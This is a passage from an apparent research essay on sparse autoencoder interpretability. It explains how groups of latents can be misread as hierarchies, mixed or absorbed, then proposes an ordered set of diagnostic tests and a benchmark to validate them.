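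The opposite mistake is to read the tiles of a manifold as a hierarchy. Suppose an SAE tiles a scale of ages, with a broad latent for 15 to 25 and a narrow one for 23 to 27. If all ages are equally common, the broad latent fires on half of the narrow one's range, so the narrow latent has no parent at a coverage threshold of 0.9. If the SAE is retrained, the broad latent might run from 18 to 28. It would then cover the narrow latent completely and count as its parent, so the researcher would see a hierarchy of ages that wasn't there before, although the underlying network hasn't changed.

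This error is also inferred, but latents that could cause it exist. Three of the character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku share a range, but only one of them fires at every line width. A search based on coverage could make that one the parent of the other two. That would be wrong because the known variables are position in the line and line width, and neither is a kind of the other.

A false taxonomy matters most when someone acts on it. For example, a researcher who wants to remove everything under "young people" would delete the broad latent and its children, and the result would depend on where the boundaries between latents happened to fall in one training run.

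### Mixed groups and missing parents

When a method merges features that only occur together, the group's directions span a subspace with no single meaning. The day cluster that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small is such a group, because its hub responds to a missing space and not to days in general. Removing the whole cluster's subspace to test whether the model needs to know the day would also remove information about spacing, and errors caused by losing that information would look like evidence about days. This consequence is inferred from the documented cluster.

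Mixing can also hide an effect in preference data. Suppose a group has five latents for refusals and five for medical vocabulary, because models often decline to give medical advice. If the preferred responses contain fewer refusals and more medical detail, five latents count −1 and five count +1. The post-training study's score would then be zero, although the model would learn both changes from the data. If only the medical vocabulary increased, the score would be 0.5, and a researcher who had named the group "refusals" would wrongly conclude that refusals had increased. Both outcomes follow from the formula and are not reported failures of the study.

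Absorption can break up a group that belongs together. In the table above, the score between the general day latent and the "Monday" latent falls from 0.27 to 0.0006 once the general latent stops firing on "Monday". If only a few children have absorbed the parent, those children drop out of the group. If most have, the general latent may drop out instead, and the group misses every value that has no latent of its own. In either case, a detector that raises an alarm when any member of the group fires will miss some of the inputs it should catch.

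Chanin and colleagues documented the gap for a single latent, the "S" detector that does not fire on "short". The closest case for a group is the number cluster that lacks "one", though Clarke and colleagues only suspect absorption there. Groups in practical use may have the same gap. For example, a group for refusals might lack the latent for refusing medical questions. This is an inference, but it seems likely given how common absorption is for first letters.

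### An order of tests

A researcher can rule out some explanations before using a group of latents, though no single test identifies the right one. The tests below are mostly ordered from least to most work. The running example is the group of nine latents from the first section: one for each day of the week, a general day latent that does not activate on "Sunday", and a timetable latent.

1. **Remove dense latents.** Set aside latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, the threshold that Sun and colleagues use, and group the rest again. If the group falls apart, a dense latent was holding it together. Keep the dense latents for later, because a real parent such as "noun" can be dense too.
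2. **Compare the conditional probabilities in both directions.** Include the activation strengths, since partial absorption weakens the parent latent without changing the firing counts.
3. **Test the candidate parent with a probe.** Train the probe on labelled text, because the latent's own firings would pass its gaps on to the probe. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, probes trained on the true labels reach an average F1 score of 0.97, while the best SAEs reach about 0.88. A probe is therefore the better guide to where a feature is present. If a "day of the week" probe responds to "Sunday" where the general latent is silent, the latent has a gap.
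4. **Inspect the group's cosines and rank.** Check whether similarity falls with distance along the supposed scale and how many dimensions the decoder directions span. The reconstruction condition from *Tree SAE* fits here as an extra check on a candidate parent.
5. **Map the receptive fields.** Write prompts that differ only in the variable, and include values between the obvious ones, such as hours around midnight. If there are two variables, plot a grid, as Cao and colleagues did for sums.
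6. **Change the corpus.** Count again on text from other sources. In documents without timetables, the timetable latent should lose its tie to the days.
7. **Refit at another width and L0.** Change one of them at a time, and also retrain once with only a new seed, to see how much any retraining would change.

The table gives the expected result of each test for idealised groups. The absorption column assumes that absorption is complete and that the features' own directions are perpendicular.

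| Test | Tiled manifold | Parent and children, no absorption | Parent absorbed by its children | Separate features that occur together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dense latents | Group remains | Group remains, unless the parent is dense | Group remains, if it formed at all | Group may fall apart |
| Conditionals in both directions | Similar both ways, or both near 0; lopsided for nested tiles | Near 1 for parent given child, lower the other way | Both near 0 | Above chance both ways, seldom near 1 |
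| Probe for the parent | May respond along the whole curve; a broad latent is silent on one unbroken stretch | Agrees with the parent latent | Responds where the parent latent is silent; the gaps follow the children | No shared parent to detect once the features occur apart |
| Cosines and rank | Cosines fall with distance; few dimensions | Near 0 between parent and child; one dimension per latent | About equal among children, higher with the parent; one dimension per latent | Near 0, unless the SAE mixes features; one dimension per latent |
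| Receptive fields | Neighbouring ranges, with meaningful values in between | Parent responds to every child's value | Parent has gaps with sharp edges | Latents respond to different variables |
| Change of corpus | Order and overlaps remain | Parent still fires wherever the child does | Parent and child still exclude each other | Tie weakens or disappears |
| New width and L0 | Borders move or tiles narrow; same subspace | Both latents persist if enough latents can be active | Gaps shrink as L0 rises | Mixed latents come apart |

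Some rows can't distinguish neighbouring columns. Conditional probabilities near zero fit both tiles and an absorbed parent, so telling them apart requires the probe, the cosines and the receptive fields. Likewise, thunder and lightning would still co-occur in a different corpus. The row on refitting is the least certain, because existing experiments usually changed width and L0 together.

Real groups may also match different columns in different rows. The days in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, seem to be categories arranged in a circle, a structure with no column of its own. A group can also contain several structures. In the running example, changing the corpus should remove the timetable latent, and the remaining eight would then need to be judged as a group of their own. When tests disagree, it is safer to split the group or report the disagreement than to go with the majority, because the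 tests aren't independent and several of them support the same explanation for the same reason.

### What a validation would need

No published study seems to have tested such a sequence on data that contain all four structures. Existing benchmarks each lack at least one. The artificial data from Bhalla and colleagues' manifold study contain 48 manifolds but no hierarchies or topics. SynthSAEBench, also from 2026, has no manifolds but allows for the other three structures. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees that extend three levels below the root, and every parent has four mutually exclusive children. A separate mechanism makes features fire together without being related in meaning. Absorption can arise in SAEs trained on these data, as it does in SAEs trained on language models.

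However, every feature in that benchmark is a single direction. The benchmark paper lists manifolds as future work and notes that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult. One likely reason is that the benchmark's main measures match each latent to one true feature. On a tiled manifold, twenty latents can belong to the same feature, and a one-to-one match would count nineteen as failures.

The benchmark also has a different purpose, which is to measure how well an SAE recovers known features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses it to check whether three common quality scores track that recovery. Neither study tests whether a researcher can look at a group of latents and identify the structure behind it.

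A suitable benchmark could start from SynthSAEBench and replace some of its features with circles, curves and surfaces. It should include the difficult cases:

- a circle whose centre lies away from the origin, so that its tiles share a direction as siblings do
- categories arranged in a ring
- nested tiles of different widths
- a topic that no latent represents
- parents whose children are neighbours on a scale

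Researchers would train several SAEs on these data, group the latents by mutual information, couplings or captions, and apply the tests without access to the true structure. They would then count how often each structure received each verdict. They would have to label absorption by comparing each parent feature with its latent in the trained SAE, because absorption isn't a property of the data. This would give error rates for each test and for the whole sequence, at least on artificial data. It would also show whether the tests that take little compute are enough for most groups or whether the compute-heavy retraining at the end often changes the verdict.
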